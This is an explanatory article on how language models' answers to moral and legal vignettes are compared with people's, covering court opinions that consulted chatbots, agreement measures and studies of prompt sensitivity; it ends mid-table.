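# Comparing language models with people on moral and legal questions, and how to test them when context matters

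## How a model's moral and legal answers are compared with people's

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by predicting which words are likely to come next. They also answer questions about whether an act was wrong or whether an insurance policy covers a loss. Researchers put the same questions to models and people and measure how closely their answers agree. In American law the comparison became a practical matter in 2024, when Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, published two opinions describing how he had asked chatbots what words mean.

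### Two opinions on ordinary meaning

James Snell installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. He was later sued over a child's injury and asked his insurer to cover the claim. His policy covered "landscaping" but did not define the word. The trial court read several dictionary definitions and held that the trampoline work fell outside them. The US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (2024) also ruled against Snell, but because he had denied doing any work on recreational or playground equipment in his insurance application, which Alabama law treats as part of the policy.

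Newsom agreed, and wrote separately about the question the court had avoided. Unless something in a legal text indicates a technical sense, many US judges read it by its ordinary meaning, which is what it would mean to ordinary speakers of the language. Newsom had looked up "landscaping" in dictionaries but still couldn't settle its ordinary meaning. A definition limited to natural improvements would exclude walkways and accent lights, and one limited to aesthetic improvements would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement, which Newsom had once done and had thought of as landscaping.

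A law clerk then asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". ChatGPT described it as altering the visible features of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", and its examples included paths, fences and water features. ChatGPT answered yes when asked directly whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. Google's Bard answered yes under a broad definition and no under a narrow one, and described the question as a matter of opinion. Newsom later decided that it was better to ask for the word's general meaning, because a dictionary also explains a word without applying it to a particular case.

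According to Judge Rosenbaum's opinion in the second case, *United States of America versus Joseph Deleon* (2024), Deleon pointed a handgun at a cashier across a shop counter, took the money and left within about a minute. Nothing in the record indicates that he touched the cashier. Federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" anyone. Newsom knew of no reputable dictionary that defines the whole phrase, so he asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash for its ordinary meaning, ten times each. The thirty answers differed in length and in their examples, but Newsom found that they shared a common core of restraint by bodily contact or by some tangible object. That reading favoured Deleon, but the court's own precedents required the opposite result, and his longer sentence stood. The models' answers did not determine the outcome of either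 case.

A judge might want such evidence because of how American courts now read statutes. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, explain that all the current Supreme Court justices practise some form of textualism, which ties a law to what its words would communicate to an ordinary reader, and that most textualists regard this as partly a question of fact. Surveys can help answer such questions, and Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested from the bench that a poll of 100 ordinary speakers would probably be the most useful way to settle them. In *Snell*, Newsom called surveys "wildly impractical" for courts and described chatbots as cheap and accessible. A chatbot can stand in for the poll only if its answers match the ones the poll would have produced.

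At least one judge has consulted a chatbot about something other than the meaning of words. The University of Melbourne's *Chatbot of the Common People* describes a February 2025 dissent by Joshua Deahl of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, in a prosecution for leaving a dog in a car on a hot day. Deahl asked ChatGPT how harmful this was, as evidence of whether the danger is common knowledge. A model may match how ordinary people use words without matching what they know, or the reverse.

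Nobody has a good count of how many judges do this. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) gave the widely repeated figure that more than 60 percent of responding judges had used AI in their judicial work. The survey behind it went to a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026) by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues. It asked how often they used each of twelve named products, including ChatGPT and the AI features of the legal database Westlaw. The 60 percent includes judges who used one of them "rarely"; 22.4 percent used one weekly or daily, and 38.4 percent never used any. When asked what they used AI for, 30.0 percent of the judges chose legal research, 4.5 percent informing decisions and 1.8 percent making decisions. Another 51 percent ticked that they did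 not use AI in their work, including fifteen who had just reported using one of the products. The survey is decent evidence that AI tools are used in judges' chambers, but almost none of how often judges consult them as Newsom did, because no option concerned the meaning of words.

### The basic experiment

Most of the research uses vignettes, short written cases that a person or a model judges. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) turns *Snell* into one. John, a contractor insured for "landscaping" work, installs a trampoline for the Smiths. Their daughter is injured on it, and they successfully sue him. The question is whether John is covered, considering only how ordinary speakers would understand "landscaping". The paper's test set is 138 similar insurance cases from an earlier study led by Brandon Waldon, in which 1,338 native English speakers in the United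 States answered "yes", "no" or "can't decide". In one case, Steve's car policy covers accessories "while in or on the car", and a minor accident damages the GPS system inside the car.

A researcher can find out which facts affect the verdicts by writing more than one version of a case and assigning the versions to participants at random. Suppose half the participants read that Steve's GPS was in the car, and the other half read that it was on the pavement beside the car. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, on average, in everything except what they read. If 90 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other answer "covered", the effect of the GPS's location is 60 percentage points. A study can vary several features at once and estimate an effect for each.

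A person in an experiment usually sees only one version of a case, because someone who saw both would notice what had changed and might adjust their answer to fit. A model carries nothing over from one new chat to the next unless a memory feature is switched on, so a researcher can give it every version hundreds of times. Within a single chat, however, earlier exchanges can affect later answers. In *Deleon*, Newsom first repeated his question to Claude in the same chat, then opened a new chat for each of the thirty later queries.

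### What repeated runs measure

The same model can give different answers to the same question because chance enters into how it writes. At each step the model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word, or piece of a word, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the likeliest candidates. In the usual scheme the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, this means

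P(yes) = 0.7^(1/T) / (0.7^(1/T) + 0.3^(1/T)).

When the same model is asked the same question repeatedly at a sampling temperature of 1, it answers "yes" in about 70 percent of runs. The share is 84 percent at a temperature of 0.5 and 60 percent at 2, and it approaches 100 percent as the temperature approaches zero.

Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman point out in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that an ordinary chat window presents one final answer from one model and hides the random process behind it. Newsom could not set the temperature in the free chatbots, but one of his clerks set it to zero through a separate OpenAI interface and got much the same definition of "physically restrained". In *Snell*, Newsom had already suggested asking a model the same question many times and noting the percentage of answers that agree.

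That percentage estimates one model's probability of answering "yes", for that wording and at that temperature. Ten thousand runs would make the estimate very precise but would still not show how many people agree. A model might answer "covered" every time in a case that splits people evenly. Adding respondents to a survey brings the result closer to the share of the population that would answer "yes", because each respondent is a different person with their own history of hearing and using the word. In *Deleon*, Newsom came close to treating the models' answers as a poll when he compared their variation to what one would hear from people stopped in the street, who would differ at the margins and agree on a core. The comparison describes how the answers look, but in a survey his thirty answers would count as three respondents at most, one for each model.

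Psychologists use the term "silicon sample" for a set of model answers that stands in for human participants. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, warns that producing one involves many analytic decisions that social scientists have paid too little attention to, and that the results may not replicate. The choice of temperature is one such decision, and in the arithmetic above it changes the share of "yes" answers from 60 percent to 100 percent.

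Repeated runs are still useful because they show how often a model's verdict changes when the question stays the same. The noise floor is the share of cases in which a model or person gives a different verdict when asked exactly the same question again. A model that answers "yes" to a case 70 percent of the time will give different answers in 42 percent of pairs of runs (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Researchers with access to a model's internal probabilities can skip the repetition. Purushothama and colleagues, for example, read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the answer. With either method, the result applies only to the version of the model tested. Nielsen and colleagues got a different answer when they put the *Snell* questions to Gemini, which had replaced Bard.

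### Three measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the share of cases in which the model's verdict matches most people's verdict. This is easy to understand, but it treats a case that people decided 51 to 49 the same as one they decided 99 to 1.

Correlating average ratings keeps that information. Moral studies often ask for a rating, such as how wrong an act was from 1 to 7, and legal studies can use the percentage of people who answered "covered". The researcher averages the human answers to each vignette, does the same for the model, and computes how closely the two sets of averages rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to +1. Correlation can miss a model's tendency to give consistently higher or lower answers than people. If 20, 50 and 80 percent of people find coverage in three cases, and a model's figures are 55, 70 and 85 percent, the correlation is a perfect +1, although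 most people reject the first claim and the model accepts it more often than not.

Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects matching verdicts for luck. Take two judges who decide the same 100 cases:

| | Judge B: yes | Judge B: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge A: yes** | 70 | 10 |
| **Judge A: no** | 10 | 10 |

Each judge answers yes in 80 percent of the cases, and they agree in 80 percent. That looks good until one asks how often they would agree if each ignored the facts and simply said yes at that same rate. Both would say yes in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of cases and both no in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent, so chance alone gives 68 percent. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was available beyond chance:

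κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two judges each say yes half the time, they would agree 50 percent of the time by chance, so 80 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.6. If both say yes much more often than no, chance agreement is higher, and the same 80 percent gives a lower kappa. A report of "80 percent agreement with humans" therefore means little unless it also shows how lopsided the verdicts were.

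### Context, rules and standards

Writers often say that a model's answers depend on context. They may mean that the answers change with relevant facts, irrelevant facts or the format of the question. In the case of Steve's GPS, whether it was in the car is a relevant fact because the policy makes coverage depend on it, so a judge should consider it. Whether Steve is rude or charming is an irrelevant fact because it has no bearing on coverage under the policy. Question format is how the case is presented to the judge, with the facts unchanged. Purushothama and colleagues use nine formats, including ones that swap "yes or no" for "no or yes", ask whether the policyholder is *not* covered, or reverse the order of two lettered options.

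A good judge's verdict should be able to change when relevant facts change, but should stay the same under the other two kinds of change. Researchers often report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict changes after a given alteration. A high flip rate can be good or bad, depending on what they altered. It also needs to be compared with the noise floor, the share of verdicts that would have changed without the alteration.

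Which facts are relevant depends on the law, and lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule states the condition that decides the answer. If the speed limit is 45 miles per hour, a driver who exceeds 45 has broken it, even on an empty road. A standard requires judgment. A driver must take reasonable care, and in thick fog 40 may be too fast. For a speed limit, a researcher can list the relevant facts in advance and mark a model's answer wrong with some confidence. This is harder for reasonable care, because the weather, the traffic and the reason for the journey may all affect the verdict, and competent people will weigh them differently.

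Researchers and judges draw three main conclusions from these comparisons. Some think models' answers can give courts useful evidence of how ordinary people judge, because models learned from vast amounts of ordinary writing. Others think the agreement is too unstable for courts to rely on, because small changes in a question's format can reverse a model's verdict. A third group thinks matching people is the wrong test for a legal decision-maker, whose job is to apply the law even when most people would decide the case differently.

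## The case that models track how ordinary people judge

When Judge Newsom wrote in *Snell*, he could draw on *Generative Interpretation* (2024), in which the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman argue that courts can use language models to estimate what a contract means. Arbel and Hoffman took the agreements that courts had interpreted in well-known contract cases and used models to estimate the ordinary meaning of a clause in context, measure its ambiguity and fill gaps the parties had left. They also used models to calculate how much weight a piece of outside evidence should get. Their opening case, as Telman recounts in *Will Artificial Intelligence Make Contract Interpretation Easier?*, arose from Hurricane Katrina. An insurance policy excluded damage caused by "floods", and the court had to decide whether the word covered water from breached levees.

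Judges have long disagreed about how far to look beyond a contract's words. Staying with the text is cheap and predictable, while admitting letters, drafts and testimony may come closer to what the parties meant but takes longer and lets in bias. Arbel and Hoffman think most parties would prefer a middle approach, and that courts can get one by using a model to predict the meaning from the text and a little context. In *Towards the End of Normative Interpretation of Contracts*, Ben-Shahar (2023) reviewed the idea favorably and thought contracts were a sensible place for courts to start automating, because reading them is among the more technical and least political things judges do.

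*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) extends the argument from the meaning of words to the "reasonable person", the imaginary figure American law uses to judge carelessness, consent and much else. Arbel's main example is a 1999 case about a Pepsi advertisement that showed a fighter jet among the prizes for collecting points. Judge Kimba Wood dismissed a claim to the jet because no reasonable, objective person would have taken the advertisement as an offer. In Arbel's view, the problem is that Pepsi was addressing teenagers and a judge alone in chambers had no way to find out how they had understood the advertisement, though Arbel doesn't argue that Wood was wrong.

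A judge could use a survey to learn what ordinary people think, but courts and agencies rarely commission them. Arbel cites an estimate of $65,000 for each survey the federal government runs. When the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, reviewed its rules on "Made in USA" labels in 2020, it relied on a survey about 25 years old. Without a survey, judges have to guess, and some doubt that they guess well. One federal appeals court has remarked that judges are not necessarily good proxies for the "unsophisticated consumers" whom debt collection law protects.

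Models might do better because of the text they are trained on. In the University of Alabama's *Thinking the Unthinkable*, Arbel writes that a model's training includes more text than a person could read in a hundred lifetimes. Much of it is ordinary people complaining, arguing and blaming one another on the internet. Arbel thinks this material, whose quality often worries engineers, may give a model better access to lay opinion than a judge has after law school and decades among lawyers. Models also lean towards common views, which is a drawback for many uses but suits a legal test based on the common view.

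### Ratings of right and wrong

The best-known early evidence came from a 2023 moral psychology paper by Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, *Can AI language models replace human participants?* The researchers gave GPT-3.5 sixteen scenarios as preparation, then had it rate 464 others from five published papers. The acts ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car. The model's ratings correlated with average human ratings at 0.95. The researchers could separate people by gender and age in one of the five sets, and there the correlation stayed above 0.93 in every group.

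Dillion and colleagues described the result as "just one anecdote" and suggested that moral ratings might be unusually easy to predict. People's ratings depend heavily on whether someone acted on purpose, whether there was damage and whether there was a vulnerable victim, and a text usually makes these features plain. GPT-3.5 did worse where intuitions compete. For example, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team but the model did not, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

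A correlation of 0.95 is also less impressive on a list that runs from cruelty to heroism than on a list of close cases, which are mostly what courts see. Models can also rank situations in the same order as people but rate them differently. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Matthew Grizzard's team compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with 940 people on 60 situations. The correlations were again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good acts as better than people did and bad acts as worse. One model used only nine different scores for all 60 situations, whereas the human averages took 57 different values.

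### Negligence, consent and a hidden fee

Arbel's experiments are a harder test because he chose findings in which ordinary people's judgments depart from legal doctrine. A model that only recited doctrine should fail to reproduce these findings. He reran three published studies on 2025 models, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and collected nearly 10,000 simulated decisions.

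Arbel presented each story in a fresh session, so a model could not adjust its answers about one version to fit its answers about another. In the main runs, Arbel also gave the model a persona to play, such as Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old Hispanic homeowner with a high school education who leans Democrat. In the negligence and consent studies, Arbel counted a replication as successful if changing the story moved the models' ratings in the same direction as people's, regardless of how far they moved.

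The negligence study repeats an experiment by the law professor Christopher Jaeger. People read about accidents that followed when someone failed to take a precaution. Jaeger varied how many people normally take it (90 percent or 10 percent) and whether it was cheap or costly. Law students learn to look first at the cost, through a formula named after Judge Learned Hand: skipping a precaution is negligent if

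B < P × L,

where B is the burden of taking it, P the probability of the accident and L the loss if it happens. On this approach what most people do is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't settle the matter. Jaeger's participants cared a great deal about what most people do and hardly at all about cost.

The consent study repeats one by Roseanna Sommers. A customer buys a product only to earn reward points for a trip, and plans to give the product to charity. In one version, the clerk lies about the product, passing off a camera as a bicycle. In the other, the product is as described but the clerk lies about the points. People said that the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet that he had consented more fully to the purchase in that version. Under legal doctrine, a lie that matters more should do more to undermine consent.

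The table gives the effects that Arbel reports for people and for the models with personas, averaged across models.

| Change to the story | Rating | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution common instead of rare | Negligence (21-point scale) | +4.98 | +9.71 |
| Precaution cheap instead of costly | Negligence (21-point scale) | +1.11 | +4.41 |
| Lie about the points instead of the product | How much the lie mattered (1 to 7) | +0.85 | +1.40 |
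| Lie about the points instead of the product | Consent (1 to 7) | +1.04 | +0.35 |

In both studies, most models showed effects in the same direction as people's. In the negligence study, six of the seven models, all but Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave more weight to common practice than to cost. In the consent study, seven of the eight models found more consent after the lie about the points, and seven of the eight rated that lie as mattering more. These results are evidence against the idea that models only repeat what textbooks say.

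Both effects were larger in the models than in people. Common practice moved the models' negligence ratings about twice as far as it moved people's, and cost moved them about four times as far. Jaeger's sample was too small to tell whether cost had any effect on people, but even the top of the plausible range for people (2.56 points) is well below the models' 4.41. Arbel suggests that the models may have picked up some of the textbook view, or that their ratings reflect a real human sensitivity to cost that a larger survey would confirm. The runs without personas favour the textbook explanation. In those runs, common practice moved the ratings by 8.50 points and cost by 6.75, so a chatbot answering in its default voice came fairly close to giving the two equal weight.

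The consent ratings show why levels matter to a court. After the lie about the points, people's average rating was 4.72 on a seven-point scale, which leans towards saying that the customer consented, while the models' average was 2.42, which clearly says that the customer did not. A judge relying on the models would have correctly learned which lie does more damage to consent, but would have wrongly concluded that ordinary people think this customer did not consent. Arbel speculates that safety training makes models cautious about consent, though his study's design cannot show this.

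The contract study concerns a $2.99 charge that appears only in the fine print after a promise of no fees. Sommers and Meirav Furth-Matzkin had asked lay people and people from elite law schools whether the consumer consented to the fee, whether it was fair and whether a court would enforce it. All eight models rated enforceability highest and fairness lowest, but so did both groups of people, so we can't tell from this order whose view the models reflect. Arbel's better test compared each model's average ratings with those of each group. Five of the eight models were closer to the lay group, which is about what chance would give. Personas moved six of the eight closer to lay opinion.

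*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) found that 26 models broadly tracked the judgments of 500 people about what counts as a reasonable number of days, dollars and the like.

### The memorisation objection

Sommers published her consent study in 2020 and Jaeger his negligence study in 2021, years before Arbel tested his models, so the training data may have included the stories together with the results. Fresh sessions don't help with this, because a model keeps what it learned in training. Arbel's point about doctrine counts against the explanation that the models memorised the textbooks, but they could still have memorised the studies. He accepts that he cannot completely rule out this kind of leakage.

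Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) challenged the 2023 moral ratings in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. Dillion and colleagues had checked whether GPT-3.5 had memorised their scenarios, but a model can also misjudge a new sentence by treating it like a familiar one that resembles it. Schröder's team took 30 of the scenarios and changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, so that the meaning changed a lot. For example, a man who cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". They showed 374 people either the original or the altered versions, and gave both to four models.

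The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original sentences, but the correlation fell to between 0.46 and 0.64 on the altered sentences. People's ratings changed by an average of 2.20 points on a scale from −4 to +4, while GPT-4o mini's changed by 0.42. People approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.6) and disapproved of one to release *rightfully* convicted prisoners (−1.35). GPT-4o mini gave both campaigns about 3.8.

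Some of the altered sentences, including one about closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito, are too absurd to matter in court, but the example about prisoners is harder to dismiss. The models were also weak by the standards of late 2026. They were GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 70b and Centaur, a version of that Llama model further trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments. Llama and Centaur reacted more to the altered wording than the two GPT models did, so the failure varies between models, and someone should repeat the test on current ones.

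Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, answer the objection with cases that could not have been in the models' training data. They study how people apply rules. Suppose a flat bans shoes to keep the floor clean. Someone who walks in wearing brand new shoes breaks the text of the rule but not its purpose, and someone with filthy bare feet defeats the purpose without breaking the text. People give weight to both text and purpose. Earlier studies had found the same pattern in models' judgments, but the cases they used had long been on the web.

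The team therefore wrote a matching set of new cases. In the old version of one case, a restaurant bans dogs to prevent disturbance, and Bill brings in a naughty monkey. In the new version, Paula brings in a squawking parrot. The team gave either the old or the new set to 115 people and to GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90b, running each model 240 times. The latest training cut-off among the four models was May 2024, and the team had finished collecting data by January 2025.

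Nunes and colleagues also tried to match the spread of the models' answers to that of people's. Repeated answers from one model vary less than answers from different people, a pattern that Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) named in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*. Nunes and colleagues ran each model at ten temperatures, calculated the standard deviation of its answers to each of the 16 old cases, and kept the temperature with the lowest mean squared error against the human standard deviations. The best temperature was 0.4 for Claude 3 Opus and 1.8 for GPT-4o, so using one temperature for all models would have suited some of them badly. The models' answers still varied less than people's, with an average standard deviation of roughly 0.6 to 0.7, compared with 1.16 for people.

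Text and purpose both still affected every model's ratings on the new cases, which rules out simple recall of published answers. The researchers had predicted that people would treat the old and new cases alike, but people gave slightly less weight to the text in the new ones. Breaking the text raised their ratings by 2.78 points, compared with 3.08 for the old cases. All four models shifted in the same direction. No model can have learned this difference from a paper, because nobody had published it. However, the human shift was tiny, and it could only have gone one of two ways, so the match in direction is modest evidence.

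The new cases leave open a subtler form of the objection. A model that had learned the general pattern of these puzzles could do well on the new set and still fail on an unfamiliar rule. The new cases replace a monkey with a parrot and a guide dog with a service dog, but they keep the same rules and story structure. One of the four rules, no vehicles in the park, has been a stock example in legal philosophy since H. L. A. Hart used it in 1958. Schröder's team tested this possibility more strictly by keeping the words and changing the meaning, and combining the two designs would be stricter still.

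### Four seconds or fifteen

Nunes and colleagues also tested for memorised answers in another way. In an earlier experiment, people who had to answer within four seconds gave more weight to a rule's purpose, and people who had to wait fifteen seconds gave more weight to its text. One explanation is that the wait lets people suppress a quick moral reaction. A model that must reply with a single number does the same amount of computation whatever the instructions say about time. The researchers told the models about the time limits anyway. They reasoned that a model that had memorised the published result should reproduce the human shift, but if it had learned how rules work, its answers should not change with the time limit.

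The time instruction did not change the answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90b. Gemini Pro 1.5 and Claude 3 Opus partly followed the human pattern. When a character had broken only the text of a rule, Gemini found a violation in 54 percent of answers under the four-second instruction and 70 percent under the fifteen-second one; Claude's figures were 89 and 98 percent. When a character had defeated only the rule's purpose, Gemini's answers barely changed with the longer time and Claude found slightly more violations, whereas people find fewer. In a later round with smaller and newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash followed the human pattern, while GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3, unlike people, gave purpose more weight after the longer time.

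Memorisation is only one possible explanation for a humanlike shift. A model that is good at predicting what people say should also predict that hurried people answer differently. For Arbel's purposes this would be a strength, since shoppers often read labels in a few seconds and a regulator wants to know what they take in. Nunes and colleagues treat it as a sign of competence when the instruction does not change a model's answers, but they acknowledge that a competent model may not answer as people do. The difficulty is that a supporter could then welcome a shift as good imitation, or the lack of one as good understanding. The experiment shows that models differ, but it does little to establish which of them a court should trust as a guide to ordinary opinion.

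The researchers later varied the actual amount of reasoning, using 2026 models that let users set it to low, medium or high. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no detectable change. Claude Sonnet 5 gave less weight to the text when it reasoned more, whereas people give the text more weight when they have to wait.

### From a shared pattern to a shared concept

Nunes and colleagues conclude that models have some real competence with the concept of a rule, and Arbel writes that models have internalised the mental patterns behind lay judgments of reasonableness. Whether they are right matters to courts, which would most want a model's help in cases where nobody has surveyed the public. If a model has something like the ordinary concept of consent, its success on Sommers's story is a reason to trust it on a new one, but if it has only picked up regularities in stories of that type,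 it may not do as well on others.

Matching answers alone can't show that models judge as people do, because different processes can produce the same answers. In Wu and Dreher (2026), *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, five models and two groups of people assessed a doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it. The models ranked the doctor's moral character across the different versions as people did, but they described the whistleblower as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. In four of the five models, competitive motives were also less strongly linked to the verdict on character than in people. Models and people could therefore disagree about a new case that depended on the doctor's motives, even though they ranked these versions the same way.

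The rule experiments support the stronger conclusion better than the moral ratings do, because they vary text and purpose separately and both effects held with new stories. In the later round of models, both effects also held when the answer scale was reversed so that 7 meant "strongly disagree". This is decent evidence of a general ability to apply short rules with a stated purpose. It is much weaker evidence about consent or reasonable care, where the relevant facts are harder to list and the models in Arbel's studies got the size of the effects wrong.

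### How Arbel would let courts use the answers

Arbel's recommendations are more modest than the phrase "generative reasonable person" suggests. He thinks models are better at showing what tends to matter to people than how much it matters. A regulator could use one to choose between two drafts of a disclosure, but not to establish that a disclosure raises people's average rating of consent from 3.2 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale. Mistral Medium came closest to people's judgments on negligence and Grok-4-Fast on consent, so a court can't assume that the most accurate model on one legal question will be the most accurate on another.

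Arbel would also give models' answers different weight depending on the legal question. Whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer is largely a question about consumers, so a model's estimate bears directly on the answer. Constitutional protections often exist to override majority opinion, so an estimate of that opinion should not decide what they require. The estimate could still lead a judge to admit that a ruling rests on a choice of values, when the judge might otherwise have written that no reasonable person could disagree. Negligence involves both what people do and what they ought to do, and Arbel would use models to inform only the factual part.

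A court that consulted a model would have to disclose the model, the prompt and any personas it used. The parties could challenge these choices or offer alternatives, much as they can with a court-appointed expert. Arbel warns against relying on models where attitudes are changing quickly, because their training reflects opinion at a past date. He also warns against simulating members of a minority instead of consulting real ones. When the stakes are high, he wants a survey or focus group to check the result.

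That last condition raises an objection that Schröder and colleagues take from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding and her co-authors: if researchers must check a model's answers against people's, they could use the people's answers and skip the model. Arbel replies that most disputes will never have a survey, so the alternative to a model's imperfect estimate is the judge's own intuition. This is the strongest point in favour of using models, but it depends on whether models predict lay opinion better than judges do. His experiments measured how close models come to lay opinion but did not test judges' predictions of it.

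## The case that the agreement is too unstable for courts

Arbel's proposal assumes that a model has a settled answer for a court to consult. Critics doubt this, because the same model can give opposite verdicts when someone rewords a question or reorders the options. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that anyone who wants courts to use models this way must close two gaps.

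The first, which they call the reliability gap, is whether the method gives the same result when repeated. They compare a judge's chat with a model to a consumer survey of one person, run by an interviewer who makes up the questions on the spot. The second, the epistemic gap, is whether the method measures what its users say it measures. A survey asking cereal buyers for the temperature of the sun's surface could be enormous and perfectly repeatable, but it would still be a bad way to learn about the sun. A model's answers are evidence of ordinary meaning only if they correspond to the judgments of people who speak the language.

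A court system could get repeatable answers by requiring every judge to use the same model, wording and temperature. But if an equally sensible wording would have produced the opposite verdict, the requirement would impose the same arbitrary answer on everyone.

### The Famiglio prenuptial agreement

Grimmelmann and his co-authors reran several experiments from Arbel and Hoffman's *Generative Interpretation*, which they regard as the most careful work by supporters of the method. One concerns a Florida divorce. The Famiglios' prenuptial agreement measured the length of the marriage up to the date either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the petition and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Arbel and Hoffman gave the clause to an OpenAI model called davinci-003, asked which filing mattered, and recorded the probabilities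 it assigned to the key word of the answer. The model gave "second" a probability of 94.72 percent and "first" 0.68 percent.

OpenAI has withdrawn davinci-003. Grimmelmann and colleagues put the same question to the replacement that OpenAI recommended and found that "first" was more than twice as likely as "second". They then mapped the replies GPT-3.5 could have given. "First" was twice as likely as "second" to fill the blank in "the ___ filing", but "second" was five times as likely as "first" in "the date of the ___ filing". A judge would see only one reply and couldn't tell that the answer had depended on whether it included the words "date of".

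The researchers also tried a multiple-choice question, so that the model couldn't phrase its own answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose option A with a probability of 91 percent, whether A was the first filing or the second. Claude 3 Sonnet's figures were 96 and 94 percent. Arbel and Hoffman had advised judges to check one company's model against another's, but here the two models agreed only in favoring the letter A, whichever filing it stood for.

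The full results are less one-sided than that pair suggests. Of the eight versions of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 tested, six leaned towards A in both orders, and the other two, including Claude 3 Opus, leaned towards the second filing wherever it appeared. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o also seemed less sensitive to the order, though they often declined to choose. But their answers changed with the spouses' names. When Jennie filed for divorce and Mark was paying, the probabilities that they immediately chose the second filing were 18 and 24 percent. With the names swapped, the figures were 49 and 47 percent. This is sensitivity to an irrelevant fact rather than to format, so tidying up the question would not remove it.

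Grimmelmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Newsom's two questions from *Snell* and got the opposite answer about the trampoline, that the work is not typically considered landscaping. Because both questions went into the same chat, the model's definition of "landscaping" in reply to the first became part of the prompt for the second. Changing the end of the definition's list of examples from "or other features" to "or other elements", which no reader would think changed the meaning, raised the odds of a "yes" about the trampoline by 71 percent.

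Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert measured the variation more simply, by putting Newsom's question to ChatGPT 100 times. Waldon and colleagues report that 68 answers were "yes", 18 were "could be, but not in the traditional sense", and 14 were "could be" if some condition held. Two answers picked at random would fall into different categories about half the time. None of the 100 was a flat "no", so a judge would have got a fairly steady answer on whether the word can cover a trampoline, but not on whether it ordinarily does.

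### Nine ways to ask about 138 insurance claims

Case studies like these show that a verdict can flip, but not how often. The insurance study by Purushothama and colleagues, first released in 2025 and revised in 2026, is much better evidence on that point. About 30 people had judged each of its 138 cases. The researchers gave GPT-4 and 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, every case in nine formats. The open models came from the GPT-2, Llama, OLMo, Mistral and Gemma families, and the largest had 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

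Several models' verdicts barely changed from case to case. When asked in the plainest format whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no", six of the 15 models each gave the same verdict in at least 127 of the 138 cases, and three of them did so in every case. Among people, the majority found coverage in 84 of the cases and no coverage in the other 54.

Two of the formats ask whether the model agrees with a statement. In one the statement is "John is covered by the insurance", and in the other it is "John is not covered by the insurance". Anyone with a view about John should agree with one statement and disagree with the other, which gives the same verdict in both formats. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, switching from the first statement to the second moved the share of "covered" verdicts by 44 percentage points. In the version trained to follow instructions, the shift was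 46 points, and nearly all verdicts on the negative statement were "not covered", meaning the model agreed with that statement almost regardless of the case. A shift of 46 points requires the verdict to change in at least about 63 of the 138 cases. The researchers read the probabilities directly instead of drawing answers at random, so random sampling can't explain the shift.

To compare all nine formats, the researchers found each model's most common verdict on each case and counted how many times each format produced a different one. The table shows their counts as percentages of the 2,070 combinations of model and case.

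| Question | Verdicts against the model's own majority |
|---|---|
| Is he covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is he covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Is he not covered, yes or no? | 24% |
| Do you agree that he is covered? | 24% |
| Option A: not covered. Option B: covered. | 24% |
| Option A: covered. Option B: not covered. | 39% |
| Do you disagree that he is not covered? | 44% |
| Do you agree that he is not covered? | 50% |
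| Do you disagree that he is covered? | 61% |

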